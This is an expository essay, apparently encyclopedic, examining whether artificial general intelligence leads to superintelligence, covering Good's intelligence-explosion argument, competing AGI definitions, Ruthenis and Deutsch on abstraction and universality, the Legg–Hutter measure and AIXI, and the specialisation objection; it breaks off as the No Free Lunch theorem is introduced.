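# Whether general intelligence implies superintelligence

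## The claim that general intelligence leads to superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an artificial system that can learn and solve problems about as well as a typical person across most kinds of mental work. Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds people across virtually all kinds of mental work. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that AGI would lead to superintelligence, perhaps quickly, because a machine with human abilities could use them to build better machines. Sceptics reply that being able to do many things does not bring unlimited skill at any of them, and that research tends to get harder as it goes on. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, and much of it comes from people using the same words for different things.

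### "General" and "human-level"

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across a very wide range of domains, including unfamiliar ones. It does not require perfection in any of them. People are the standard example because they can learn organic chemistry and contract law, even though evolution did not prepare them for either.

People are the only undisputed example of general intelligence, so writers often use "general" and "human-level" interchangeably. Generality is the breadth of problems a system can take on, whereas "human-level" describes depth, or how well the system does at them compared with a person. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) bases a grading scheme on this distinction. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the scheme: a "competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile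 of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" one at the 90th and a "virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody.

Breadth and depth of ability can vary separately. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, does this far better than any person but can do nothing else. It is harder to picture the opposite, a machine that could learn any subject from scratch, such as chemistry or contract law, but was slower and clumsier at each than most adults. The scheme's lowest AI grade, "emerging", comes fairly close. It covers chatbots such as Google's Bard, whose abilities are broad but inconsistent, at about the level of an unskilled person.

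*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and denies that human performance measures generality at all. It argues that human skill reflects adaptation to a narrow range of natural and cultural tasks, and that "human" is a poor standard because people differ enormously in education, culture and access to tools. This is a fair objection to using people to define generality, but it has less force against comparing machines with people, which is what matters here, because one can still ask whether a machine beats a particular group of people at a particular list of tasks.

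An argument from general intelligence to superintelligence therefore has to include a claim about depth. Breadth alone does not imply depth unless one accepts the threshold view. On that view, general intelligence is either present or absent, and a system that has it differs in kind from one that lacks it.

### Good's argument of 1965

The best-known argument comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked on German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. According to Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, IBM asked Good in 1960 to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network. Good gave the first talks on the subject two years later. These led to his paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which predicts that the first ultraintelligent machine will probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

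An "ultraintelligent machine", in Good's sense, far surpasses any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity. The argument itself takes up a few lines. With its unstated steps filled in, it runs:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the ultraintelligent machine will be better at it than any person.
3. A machine that designs better than its own designers can design a machine more intelligent than itself, and each successor can do the same.
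4. Each machine does what it is capable of.

Conclusion: a series of ever more intelligent machines will follow, an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence will fall far behind.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the reasoning behind premise 3. He argues that a machine that is better than people at designing machines can produce something more intelligent than the best machine people could design. If people designed the first machine, it can therefore produce something more intelligent than itself. Chalmers also made premise 4 explicit, since a machine might be able to build a successor but lack the motive or the means.

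Good famously concluded that the ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Barrat points out that people who quote the line usually drop its ending, where Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In a passage included in organism.earth's collection of quotations, Good also said that such a machine would more likely than not appear within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the timing, but that does not affect his reasoning.

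Applying Good's argument to AGI raises a more serious difficulty. The argument starts with a machine that already far surpasses everyone at everything. That machine is a superintelligence by present-day definitions, so the argument leads from superintelligence to greater superintelligence. AGI is a much lower starting point. A typical person cannot design an AI system, and a machine with only a typical person's abilities would be worse at it than the engineers who built the machine.

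The argument therefore needs a reason to think that a machine of roughly ordinary human ability will lead to one that outdoes the best human designers. One possible reason is that the first AGI might be superhuman at AI research. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, expect it to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current systems already are. Engineers could also run many copies of the machine, or run it faster. But each of these is a further claim that needs its own support.

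### Three claims that often travel together

When people say that AGI implies superintelligence, they may mean any of the following:

- (a) Intelligence above the human level is possible.
- (b) Building AGI will lead to it.
- (c) The step from AGI to superintelligence will be fast.

Claim (a), that greater-than-human intelligence is possible, needs only a weakened form of premise 1 of Good's argument, that somebody *could* build such a machine, whether or not anybody does. Anyone who denies this must hold that the human brain is at or near the ceiling for intelligence of any kind. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human processing is close to the physical limits, and Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI will level off near human ability, at least where many AI systems work together. Both judgements depend on the assumption that one can meaningfully rank minds by intelligence,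 which some critics dispute.

The claim that AGI will lead to superintelligence (b) needs more assumptions. Greater-than-human intelligence has to be possible, and there has to be some path to it from AGI. Good's path requires the step from ordinary ability to better-than-expert design, and then premises 2 to 4. But (b) could be true without self-improvement, for instance if human engineers kept adding computing power. On either path the work has to continue, and a war, a ban or a loss of interest could stop it. Chalmers calls such obstacles "defeaters" and builds an exception for them into his argument.

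Speed (c) is the most demanding of the three, because Good's premises include nothing about time or the size of the improvement from one machine to the next. Suppose capability could be measured as a number and each machine takes a year to design its successor. If every successor is 10 per cent more capable than its parent, the hundredth is nearly 14,000 times as capable as the original. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on without end, every machine still surpasses its parent and premises 3 and 4 still hold, but no machine is ever as much as 22 per cent more capable than the first. The explosion therefore needs a further premise about how large the gains stay, and a fast explosion also needs one about how long each gain takes.

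The philosopher David Thorstad directs most of the criticism in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) at the claim that general intelligence leads to superintelligence. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that artificial systems may come close to human intelligence, but objects to the growth that other writers then assume. Even steady exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year. It would take 20 years if intelligence doubled every two years.

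"Fast" can also refer to very different timescales. For Chalmers, "soon after" means within decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as Thorstad reports, reserves "fast takeoff" for minutes, hours or days. There could be enough evidence to support Chalmers's version while Bostrom's remains implausible.

### How far apart the two bars stand

The size of the step in (b) and (c) depends on how one defines AGI and superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues' definitions make it large. Their AGI performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Their superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it does so across virtually all domains, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The system would have to do roughly hundreds of thousands of years' worth of expert work within one year.

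The imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010, because with better tools they might build a superintelligence of their own and hand it the problem. The report also considers a higher bar, at which adding a large group of people to the system would make virtually no difference to its performance, but does not use it. The report acknowledges that a system that matched human experts across a broad set of tasks without surpassing them would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, though by the report's own definitions it falls somewhere in the middle.

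Other writers define AGI differently. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require an AI to match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which they divide into ten equally weighted groups of abilities. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) reserves the term for a system that can do, unaided, everything the most capable people can.

| Source | Bar for AGI | Bar for superintelligence |
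|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues | Median human on most cognitive tasks | Better than tens of thousands of coordinated experts working for ten years |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adult | Greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest |
| Chalmers | Average human | As far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse |
| *Keep the Future Human* | The most capable humans, at everything | Feats beyond any collection of humans |

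Whether general intelligence leads quickly to superintelligence depends heavily on the standard used to define AGI. An AGI that meets the standard in *Keep the Future Human* can, by definition, do whatever the best AI researchers do, so little further argument is needed to reach Good's second premise. The essay's baseline picture of superintelligence is a large number of such AGIs, each well above the top human experts and running at a hundred times human speed. If AGI only has to match the median human, it arrives sooner but is much further from superintelligence. Two people could therefore agree about every machine that anyone will build over the next twenty years and still disagree about whether AGI led quickly to superintelligence, because they define AGI differently.

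Uneven abilities also complicate the measurement. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, a total score of 57 per cent, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories. If the definition of AGI requires every ability, a system qualifies only when its weakest ability meets the standard. By then its strongest abilities may be far beyond any human's, so it may already have covered part of the distance to superintelligence.

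### Whether general intelligence has already arrived

Some academics set a low enough standard for general intelligence that they think existing systems meet it. In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argue that current large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already have general intelligence. They think much of the resistance to this conclusion comes from confusion, and Chen says in a university article by Erika Johnson that the debate "often conflates general intelligence with superintelligence".

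They judge general intelligence by the standard we apply to people. No individual knows everything or has mastered every field, so general intelligence cannot require either. They argue that it also doesn't require a humanlike mind or abilities beyond the human range. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation, the middle includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and the top consists of revolutionary scientific discoveries. In their assessment, the leading models had reached the lower two. Hardly any human reaches the top tier, so making it the test of general intelligence would mean that almost no one has it.

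The argument is persuasive on that point but weaker on the gaps in the models' abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for long-term memory storage, yet nearly all adults can remember next week what they learned today. Whether this failure disqualifies the model depends on how uneven one thinks a general intelligence's abilities can be. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to the *Nature* comment, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and suggests that the question itself may be the larger problem.

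AI systems have since moved towards the top tier, at least in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that proved solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. A superintelligence would need superhuman results like this in nearly every field.

If Chen and colleagues are right, general intelligence has existed since at least early 2026, and superintelligence did not automatically come with it. That would refute the crudest version of the claim, that a general intelligence is already a superintelligence or becomes one overnight. Whether today's systems or later ones will lead to superintelligence over a longer period is still open.

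### Routes from AGI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four technological pathways: greater scale, new kinds of algorithm, large collectives of AI systems, and AI that improves AI. The arguments that general intelligence would carry a system past human ability rely on three broader routes, which could operate at the same time:

- More abstraction. A system that can form new concepts without limit might come to understand anything that can be understood, including things no person has grasped.
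- More speed and more copies. A system no cleverer than a person might still outdo people by thinking faster, or by working as thousands of identical copies that share what they learn.
- Self-improvement. A system that can do AI research might help to build a better system, which would then do the research better, as in Good's argument.

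## From forming new abstractions to understanding anything

An abstraction is a concept that summarises many details by the behaviour they share. An economist, for example, can reason about a market without following any one of its thousands of traders. Some writers hold that general intelligence is the ability to keep forming new abstractions and to reason with them, and that a machine with this ability could in principle understand anything.

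Thane Ruthenis's *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023) builds a detailed argument on this idea. The essay is mainly about AI safety, but its account of general intelligence doesn't depend on the safety argument. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing, starts from almost the same premise and concludes that no machine could be fundamentally more intelligent than people.

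### Ruthenis's argument

With the last step taken from his answers to readers, the argument runs:

1. Reality has many levels, and mathematics can describe the objects at every level.
2. A mind that can build new abstractions of any kind, and reason with them, can model the objects at any level.
3. Humans have this ability. Their only limits are how much they can hold in mind and how fast they can process it.
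4. A machine with the same ability need not have the same limits.

Conclusion: a machine with general intelligence can surpass humans.

The levels matter because each has its own rules. A ball does not behave like the particles that make it up, and the rules of storytelling have little to do with the rules of grammar. Skill at one level therefore does little to prepare a mind for the next, where it has to form new concepts. Ruthenis thinks any mind in a world much larger than itself would need this ability, because it could never store the world in full detail. Abstractions also save effort. A chess player who sees a long series of moves as a single strategy has less to remember and more capacity left for planning.

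As evidence that humans have the ability, Ruthenis points out that nobody has yet found anything in nature that people cannot model, at least with pen and paper. He adds that if human intelligence were not general, we might see, for example, octopuses regularly getting what they want through actions that no human could understand. Instead, people seem able to work out what an animal is doing and why.

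People could not easily recognise a gap in their own understanding. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* says that we can't think of something no human can think of, and can only notice that we are confused. The octopus example partly answers this difficulty, since we could see an animal succeed at something and not understand how it did it. But animals are an easy test, because the minds most likely to baffle us would be more capable than ours, and we have none to study.

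On the last step, Ruthenis says that people are not superintelligent because the brain gives their general ability limited computing power and little control over the rest of the mind. People can't simply rewrite their instincts, for example. He sees no reason for a machine to stop at exactly the same point. This is plausible and supports the claim that greater-than-human intelligence is possible, but it doesn't establish how much ability a machine would gain from more memory or processing. One commenter objected that a jump in ability when a machine becomes general could easily end at or below the human level.

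### An all-or-nothing ability

Ruthenis holds the threshold view, and supports it with two analogies.

His first analogy is with Turing-completeness. A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation, given unlimited time and memory, so it can imitate any other computer. Ordinary programming languages are Turing-complete, unlike a simple pocket calculator. A system that falls just short of Turing-completeness can't imitate every other computer, however much memory it has.

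Probability theory provides the other analogy. The rules of probability follow from a few basic requirements for reasoning under uncertainty, such as that two valid ways of working out an answer should agree. A reasoner who breaks these rules gets into serious trouble. Ruthenis takes this to suggest that some abilities have only one correct form. If general intelligence is one of them, an artificial version would have to be general in the same sense as ours.

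The analogies show that sharp thresholds and unique solutions exist in mathematics, but not that general intelligence is another example. Ruthenis offers them mainly to make the idea seem less strange. He argues for it more directly in the replies, where he divides general intelligence into a Turing-complete way of representing new things and a planning method that can use whatever the mind represents.

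Ruthenis illustrates the planning method with a person who has completely forgotten noughts and crosses, hears the rules again and has an hour to prepare for a match against a machine that moves at random. He expects the person to win easily. They could see from the rules that the centre square is valuable before playing even an imaginary game. On his account, an animal has to eat a new fruit to find out whether it is good, whereas a general planner can work out what to do with a new concept before having any experience of it.

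Ruthenis says the planning method is all-or-nothing because it requires Turing-completeness, which is itself all-or-nothing. This does not follow. A chess program cannot play without a way to generate legal moves, which it either has or lacks, yet chess programs range from hopeless to superhuman. Planning with new concepts could vary just as widely.

He allows for some of this variation with his own caveat that a new general intelligence could start out weak. When a general planner first forms inside an AI system, it might have little computing power, run only occasionally, give way to older habits or be unskilled at directing itself. Humans, similarly, lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after their brains reached modern size.

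Even so, Ruthenis expects the weak period to be short or absent. He thought the large language models of 2023 had extremely advanced "instincts" but no general planner. If developers found a way to add one, it would immediately have far more computing power and training than it needed, and it might become strongly superintelligent within a few steps of a single training run. Besides a threshold, this prediction requires that language models lack only one component and that this component would improve greatly with the resources already available.

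The caveat makes the threshold view hard to test, because a weak general intelligence might behave just like a very large collection of fixed skills. Ruthenis gave GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, an under 2 per cent chance of being even a weak general intelligence. Part of his evidence was that language models had made no scientific breakthroughs, but AI has since made some, such as the Navier–Stokes proof.

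He proposes a test in which researchers would choose an obscure branch of mathematics, train a model only on what people knew before a certain date, and guide it step by step through the later discoveries. Each step should be small, but the total distance should be too great for a single leap, so that the model could succeed only by storing its new concepts and building on them. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes a more ambitious test, from a 2025 exchange in which Deutsch agreed that a model would qualify as AGI if it solved quantum gravity and could explain its reasoning.

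### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch calls humans "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. Part of his case comes from physics. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School website (2012), he argues that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical process in as much detail as anyone likes. Because brains are physical, he concludes that AGI must be possible. By the same reasoning, no alien or machine can carry out a kind of computation that a person with enough time and memory could not.

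The other part concerns how knowledge grows. Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people learn by guessing at explanations and criticising them. Deutsch thinks humans acquired the unlimited form of this ability in a single "jump to universality", and that AGI will need the same jump. "Once it can do the basic thing, it can do everything," he told the investor Naval in the interview *David Deutsch* (2023).

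The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply, from *The Beginning of Infinity*, that computers can help us overcome limits of speed or memory, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If no amount of such help were enough, part of the world would be inexplicable, and Deutsch regards that idea as little better than an appeal to the supernatural.

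The second half of this reply is weak. Something humans could never grasp might still have an explanation that another kind of mind could follow. Calling it inexplicable assumes that anything with an explanation has one humans can understand, which is the point in dispute.

The physics doesn't settle the matter either, because carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. One commenter on the same page says that, with an infinite notebook and unlimited time, they could probably calculate an enormous value of the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast, but would have no real grasp of the result. Another says that they could have followed the rules of formal logic at nursery-school age without any idea of what the rules were for.

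Deutsch says there could be several levels of universality, rather than simply equating computing with explaining, and he assumes only tentatively that people reached them all in one jump. The universality of computation has strong support from mathematics and physics, but the claim that humans can understand every explanation is a philosophical conjecture.

### Where Ruthenis and Deutsch disagree

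Both writers believe that humans crossed a threshold that other animals did not, and that a generally intelligent machine could understand the same range of things as a person. Ruthenis even says that general-intelligence algorithms are "equal in their generality". Neither expects a machine to have thoughts that humans could not understand even in principle.

Ruthenis and Deutsch disagree about the effects of differences in speed and memory. Ruthenis thinks a machine could have so much more of both that it would far outperform people. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues that technology can even out these differences, because any hardware that speeds up a machine's thinking can speed up human thought too.

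Deutsch's reply depends on brain-enhancing technology that does not yet exist. An AGI is software, so it can move to a faster chip, but a brain cannot. In *David Deutsch*, an episode of the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, Patel doubted that anyone could expand the brain's speed and memory so easily. People can use the faster chip as a tool, but a calculator speeds up arithmetic without making its owner think faster. Deutsch may be right about the distant future, but machines could be far ahead of people for a long time before then.

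Their disagreement is also partly about what counts as superior. A superintelligence must far outperform humans, but it doesn't need to have thoughts that humans could never have. A machine that did a century of research in an afternoon could qualify, even if a person could eventually follow every step. So someone can accept Deutsch's view of what humans can understand and still expect superintelligence.

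Patel cited a survey in which more than a fifth of Americans could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, except for people with brain defects, the difference between them and physicists is "software", by which he means their knowledge, culture and interests. Even if he is right, people with the same potential range can achieve very different things. Deutsch himself wrote in his Oxford Martin School essay that an exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most others.

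Deutsch's account of prehistory also counts against the idea that general intelligence automatically brings rapid progress. He believes that early humans could already create new explanations, but that their cultures suppressed new ideas, which led to hundreds of thousands of years of near stasis. Historians may doubt that explanation, but the long delay is still a problem for anyone who expects explosive progress as soon as general intelligence appears, since humans are the only known example. An AGI would have a much better start, though, in a society that already has science and computers.

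### What is possible and what is practical

Universality describes what a system could do with unlimited time and memory, while efficiency describes how much of each it needs. Deutsch accepts this distinction. He told Patel that nobody could solve many versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, within the age of the universe. He sees this as a limit on resources, not on universality. But whether AGI leads to superintelligence depends heavily on resources.

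The difference can be enormous, as an example shows. Suppose a scientist wants a theory that explains some observations, and treats a theory as a computer program that reproduces them. One way to find it is to try every possible program. This method is universal, because it will eventually reach any theory that somebody could write as a program. It requires no insight. A program *n* bits long is a string of *n* zeros and ones, so there are 2ⁿ programs of that length, and every extra bit doubles the work. At a billion programs a second, the search takes:

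| Length of program | Time to try every program of that length |
|---|---|
| 40 bits | 18 minutes |
| 60 bits | 37 years |
| 80 bits | 38 million years |
| 100 bits | 40 trillion years |

A hundred bits is only about twelve characters of ordinary text, yet the search would take nearly 3,000 times the present age of the universe. Even that estimate is optimistic, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify them in advance, so the scientist would have to decide when to give up on each one.

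Faster hardware helps little. A computer a million times as fast could search programs only about 20 bits longer in the same time, and the 100-bit search would still take it 40 million years. But if the scientist discovered that the theory has two independent halves of 50 bits each, and could test them separately, even the original computer would finish in 26 days.

A good abstraction can provide this kind of shortcut by dividing a problem into parts. This works only if the problem can be divided that way and somebody finds the division, and universality doesn't guarantee either. Deutsch himself describes the search for understanding as taking place in a space of ideas "far too large to be searched exhaustively".

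Practical program-searching systems rely on built-in shortcuts. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, which looks for short programs that explain the examples in ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles. It improves candidate programs by a kind of artificial evolution, and pattern-matchers with basic built-in knowledge speed up the search by guiding where it looks. AlexNot solved about 13 per cent of a public set of puzzles, using roughly 30 seconds of processor time on each.

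Ruthenis uses the distinction between universality and efficiency to argue against language models. He accepts that training ever larger models on ever more varied problems might eventually produce general intelligence, but suspects that this would be ruinously expensive. His own argument has to meet the same standard. He describes general intelligence as something that quickly finds good ways to act in a new environment, without much trial and error. That is a claim about efficiency, but the comparison with Turing-completeness supports only universality.

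Human history is some evidence of efficiency, since people discovered quantum physics without trying every theory. But the discovery took many generations, and a student still needs years to learn the theory. One commenter who agrees with Ruthenis about the threshold takes this as a sign that humans are barely over it.

How quickly a general intelligence could improve also depends on how it works. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* contrasts two possibilities. In one, a single efficient method works across nearly all real-world problems, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the other, general intelligence is a collection of narrow methods plus a way of choosing, creating and combining them. Getting better at one subject would then do little for the others, and progress would be much slower. Both systems would count as general, so generality alone does not imply rapid improvement.

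### Replies to Ruthenis

In the longest exchange beneath the essay, a commenter called cfoster0 points out that the threshold for Turing-completeness is extremely low. A computer with a single type of instruction can reach it. So can Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. A universal computer can run a brilliant program, but somebody still has to find that program. Engineers crossed the threshold decades ago and have since combined universal computers with many planning methods, without any sudden leap. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable model of the world, has not led to one either.

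Ruthenis answers that Turing-completeness is only a prerequisite. The planning method he has in mind is useful only to a mind that already has a complicated model of the world and many rules of thumb. If it were useful without them, he argues, the hand-programmed AI of the last century would have succeeded.

This answer preserves the threshold but weakens the analogy with Turing-completeness, because Rule 110 is Turing-complete without any knowledge of the world. If general intelligence becomes useful only after a mind has learned a great deal, its usefulness may grow gradually as the mind learns.

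Another objection from cfoster0 is that people once thought logic, planning, strategy games, language and art all required some core of general intelligence, but engineers later built these abilities without one. Ruthenis replies that existing systems apply a fixed, though enormous, set of abstractions. In his example, a language model sees a nonsense word defined as −1 and correctly adds 3 to it, using the idea of a variable, which it already had. Inventing a new field of mathematics, he says, would require new ideas at every stage.

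The historical record gives some reason to doubt claims that the *next* ability needs a special ingredient, but it can't rule one out, because engineers have mostly automated tasks that people already knew how to do. The two sides also need to agree on what counts as a new abstraction. Otherwise, Ruthenis could describe any success as a recombination of old abstractions.

cfoster0 and Ruthenis also disagree about what sets humans apart from other animals. cfoster0 thinks language and culture are enough to explain the difference. Other animals can learn from experience and form simple abstractions, but each generation has to start almost from the beginning, whereas people inherit what earlier generations worked out. Ruthenis thinks language and culture would be impossible without the general ability. If so, it is hard to tell by observation which explanation is right. The cultural explanation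 is simpler, and it gives no reason to expect a leap when an AI system acquires some missing algorithm. But anyone who accepts it still has to explain why only humans developed such a rich culture. Other commenters suggest that humans started with some mental advantage, or had hands well suited to using tools.

One commenter agrees that universality is all-or-nothing but expects no jump when a system reaches it, because the underlying skills improve gradually. Another compares general intelligence to the sum of a geometric series, which can be read as a chain of ideas. If each idea leads on average to half of another, the chain totals two ideas (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). At an average of 0.9 the total is ten, and at 1 it has no limit. Gradual improvement could therefore produce modest gains for a long time and then a chain that never ends. The sum does not include the time each idea takes, so it doesn't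 show whether the chain would be fast.

Ruthenis argues that a system below the threshold needs outside correction whenever it meets something new, while one above it can keep building on its own abstractions. The commenter who expects no jump accepts that this would create a new feedback loop, but sees no reason to think it would be stronger than existing ones, such as AI helping researchers build better AI.

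In response, Ruthenis suggests that existing scientific data may contain many unnoticed discoveries. If so, a superintelligence could make rapid progress by thinking, without waiting for new experiments. He cites protein folding, where AI learned to predict shapes better than any hand-designed method.

That example only partly supports him. It shows that people had not extracted everything useful from their existing data. But AlphaFold learned from a large collection of protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and many fields have no comparable data. It is also a narrow system, so its success is no evidence that general intelligence would set off a more powerful feedback loop.

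## General learners and the objection from specialisation

A general learner is a single learning procedure that can acquire skill in many different domains without anyone redesigning it for each one. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was not one. It could beat a world champion, but a change to the rules of chess would have made it useless until its engineers reworked it. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, come much closer, since the same basic design can learn from text, images or tables of numbers.

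In theory, a general learner could be far better than any person at almost everything. Critics reply that no real system can be truly general, because limited resources force every system, people included, to specialise.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula.

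An agent can be anything that makes choices, such as a program or a person. Its environment sends it an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Guessing "one" is best if the coins are fair, but an intelligent player who kept seeing two heads would change strategy.

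The agent's score combines its results in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is one environment. It hands out the rewards, so it also sets the goal.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
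- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's "universal intelligence".

The weights fall quickly as descriptions get longer. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. A perfect score in the 10-bit environment therefore counts as much as perfect scores in 1,024 of the 20-bit environments.

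Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They favoured simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, and Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should have the same preference for simplicity.

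*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) disputes this choice, rejecting Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, and Legg and Hutter expect that number to be small for reasonable languages. But even 10 extra bits would divide an environment's weight by 1,024.

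The formula ranks simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores badly. One that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, then usually repeats whatever worked best, scores higher. Planning ahead improves the score further. In a playground game where resting gives a small reward immediately and climbing the slide gives none until the ride down, only an agent that looks two steps ahead can work out that it should climb.

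The agent with the table also scores higher than Deep Blue, because it can learn something in almost any environment, while Deep Blue can only play chess. But few people would find the agent more useful. A high score for breadth does not guarantee excellence at anything people care about.

Legg and Hutter were unsure how people would score. They expected people to do well in extremely simple environments. In more complex ones, they thought people might not do much better than some existing learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the senses.

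### AIXI, the best possible general learner

AIXI is the theoretical agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. It works as follows:

1. It treats every environment a computer could simulate as a possible description of the world, and starts by considering the simpler ones more probable.
2. After each observation, it raises the probability of the descriptions that predicted the observation well and lowers the others.
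3. It works out what each possible plan would earn under every remaining description, taking account of how probable each one is.
4. It takes the first step of the best plan, observes the result and starts again from step 2.

AIXI needs no separate rule to make it explore, because an experiment is already part of a good plan if it is likely to reveal something that will earn more reward later. Once the agent is sure enough about its environment, it stops exploring.

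AIXI is the best agent on average, but not in every environment. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a stranger offers you twenty $10 notes, one at a time. You get the note each time you say "yes", until the thirteenth round, when the stranger shoots you for saying it. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Genewein and colleagues point out that a specialised algorithm can similarly beat AIXI on a narrow set of tests. AIXI's advantage appears as the range of tests widens.

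People make avoidable mistakes, so they score lower than AIXI and are not at the top of this scale. But the formula doesn't show how far below the top they are. It also gives most weight to the simplest environments, where people may already be close to perfect.

AIXI also cannot be built. No program can find the shortest description of every input, because no program can always determine which candidate programs will eventually finish. Planning would be impractical even without that problem. With four possible actions and ten possible responses at each turn, the next ten turns could go in about ten thousand trillion ways, and AIXI would have to consider each of them under every possible description of the world.

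Programs can approximate AIXI more closely with more computing time, so with enough time one of them should outscore people. But according to Genewein, Legg, Hutter and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power to make steady gains. The score does not take computing power into account. Legg and Hutter say they would count an impossibly large table of stored answers as intelligent if it performed well.

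AIXI therefore supports the claim that greater-than-human intelligence is possible in principle, but not the claim that a practical machine could be far more intelligent than people. Genewein and colleagues see a possible link between AIXI and existing systems, because training a model to predict enormous amounts of text can be seen as a limited version of AIXI's method of prediction. Adding planning to such a model might then make it much more capable, though they describe the arguments for this as neither complete nor conclusive.

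### The case for specialisation

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that even human intelligence "is not general in any meaningful way". Its four authors include Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist.

They argue that evolution prepared people for the tasks that kept their ancestors alive. Walking seems much easier to us than chess, but engineers found chess much easier to automate. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, yet writing a program that beats him is no longer difficult. On their view, he is good at chess only compared with other people, who are all bad at it.

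People nevertheless feel general because they can't see their own blind spots. For example, no person could learn most of the possible rules that assign a yes or no to every combination of 60 yes-or-no facts. There are about a billion billion combinations, and nearly all the rules have no pattern, so writing one down would take about 144,000 terabytes.

The other part of the argument is that a system with a fixed amount of energy or computing power has to divide it among the tasks it learns. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the share for each shrinks towards zero, whereas a specialist can devote all of its resources to one task. Goldfeder and colleagues compare this with biology, where a species that can live in many habitats never has the ideal combination of traits for any one of them.

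Proponents of the objection also give examples from AI. Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, because the tasks compete for the same capacity. Some large models reduce this problem by sending each input to a specialised part of the network, so even apparently general systems may specialise internally. AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on proteins, and the objection's proponents doubt that a machine that also had to fold laundry could match it.

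### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues support their case with the No Free Lunch theorem, which has several versions. The one David Wolpert proved in 1996 is about learning from examples, and a very small case shows how it works.

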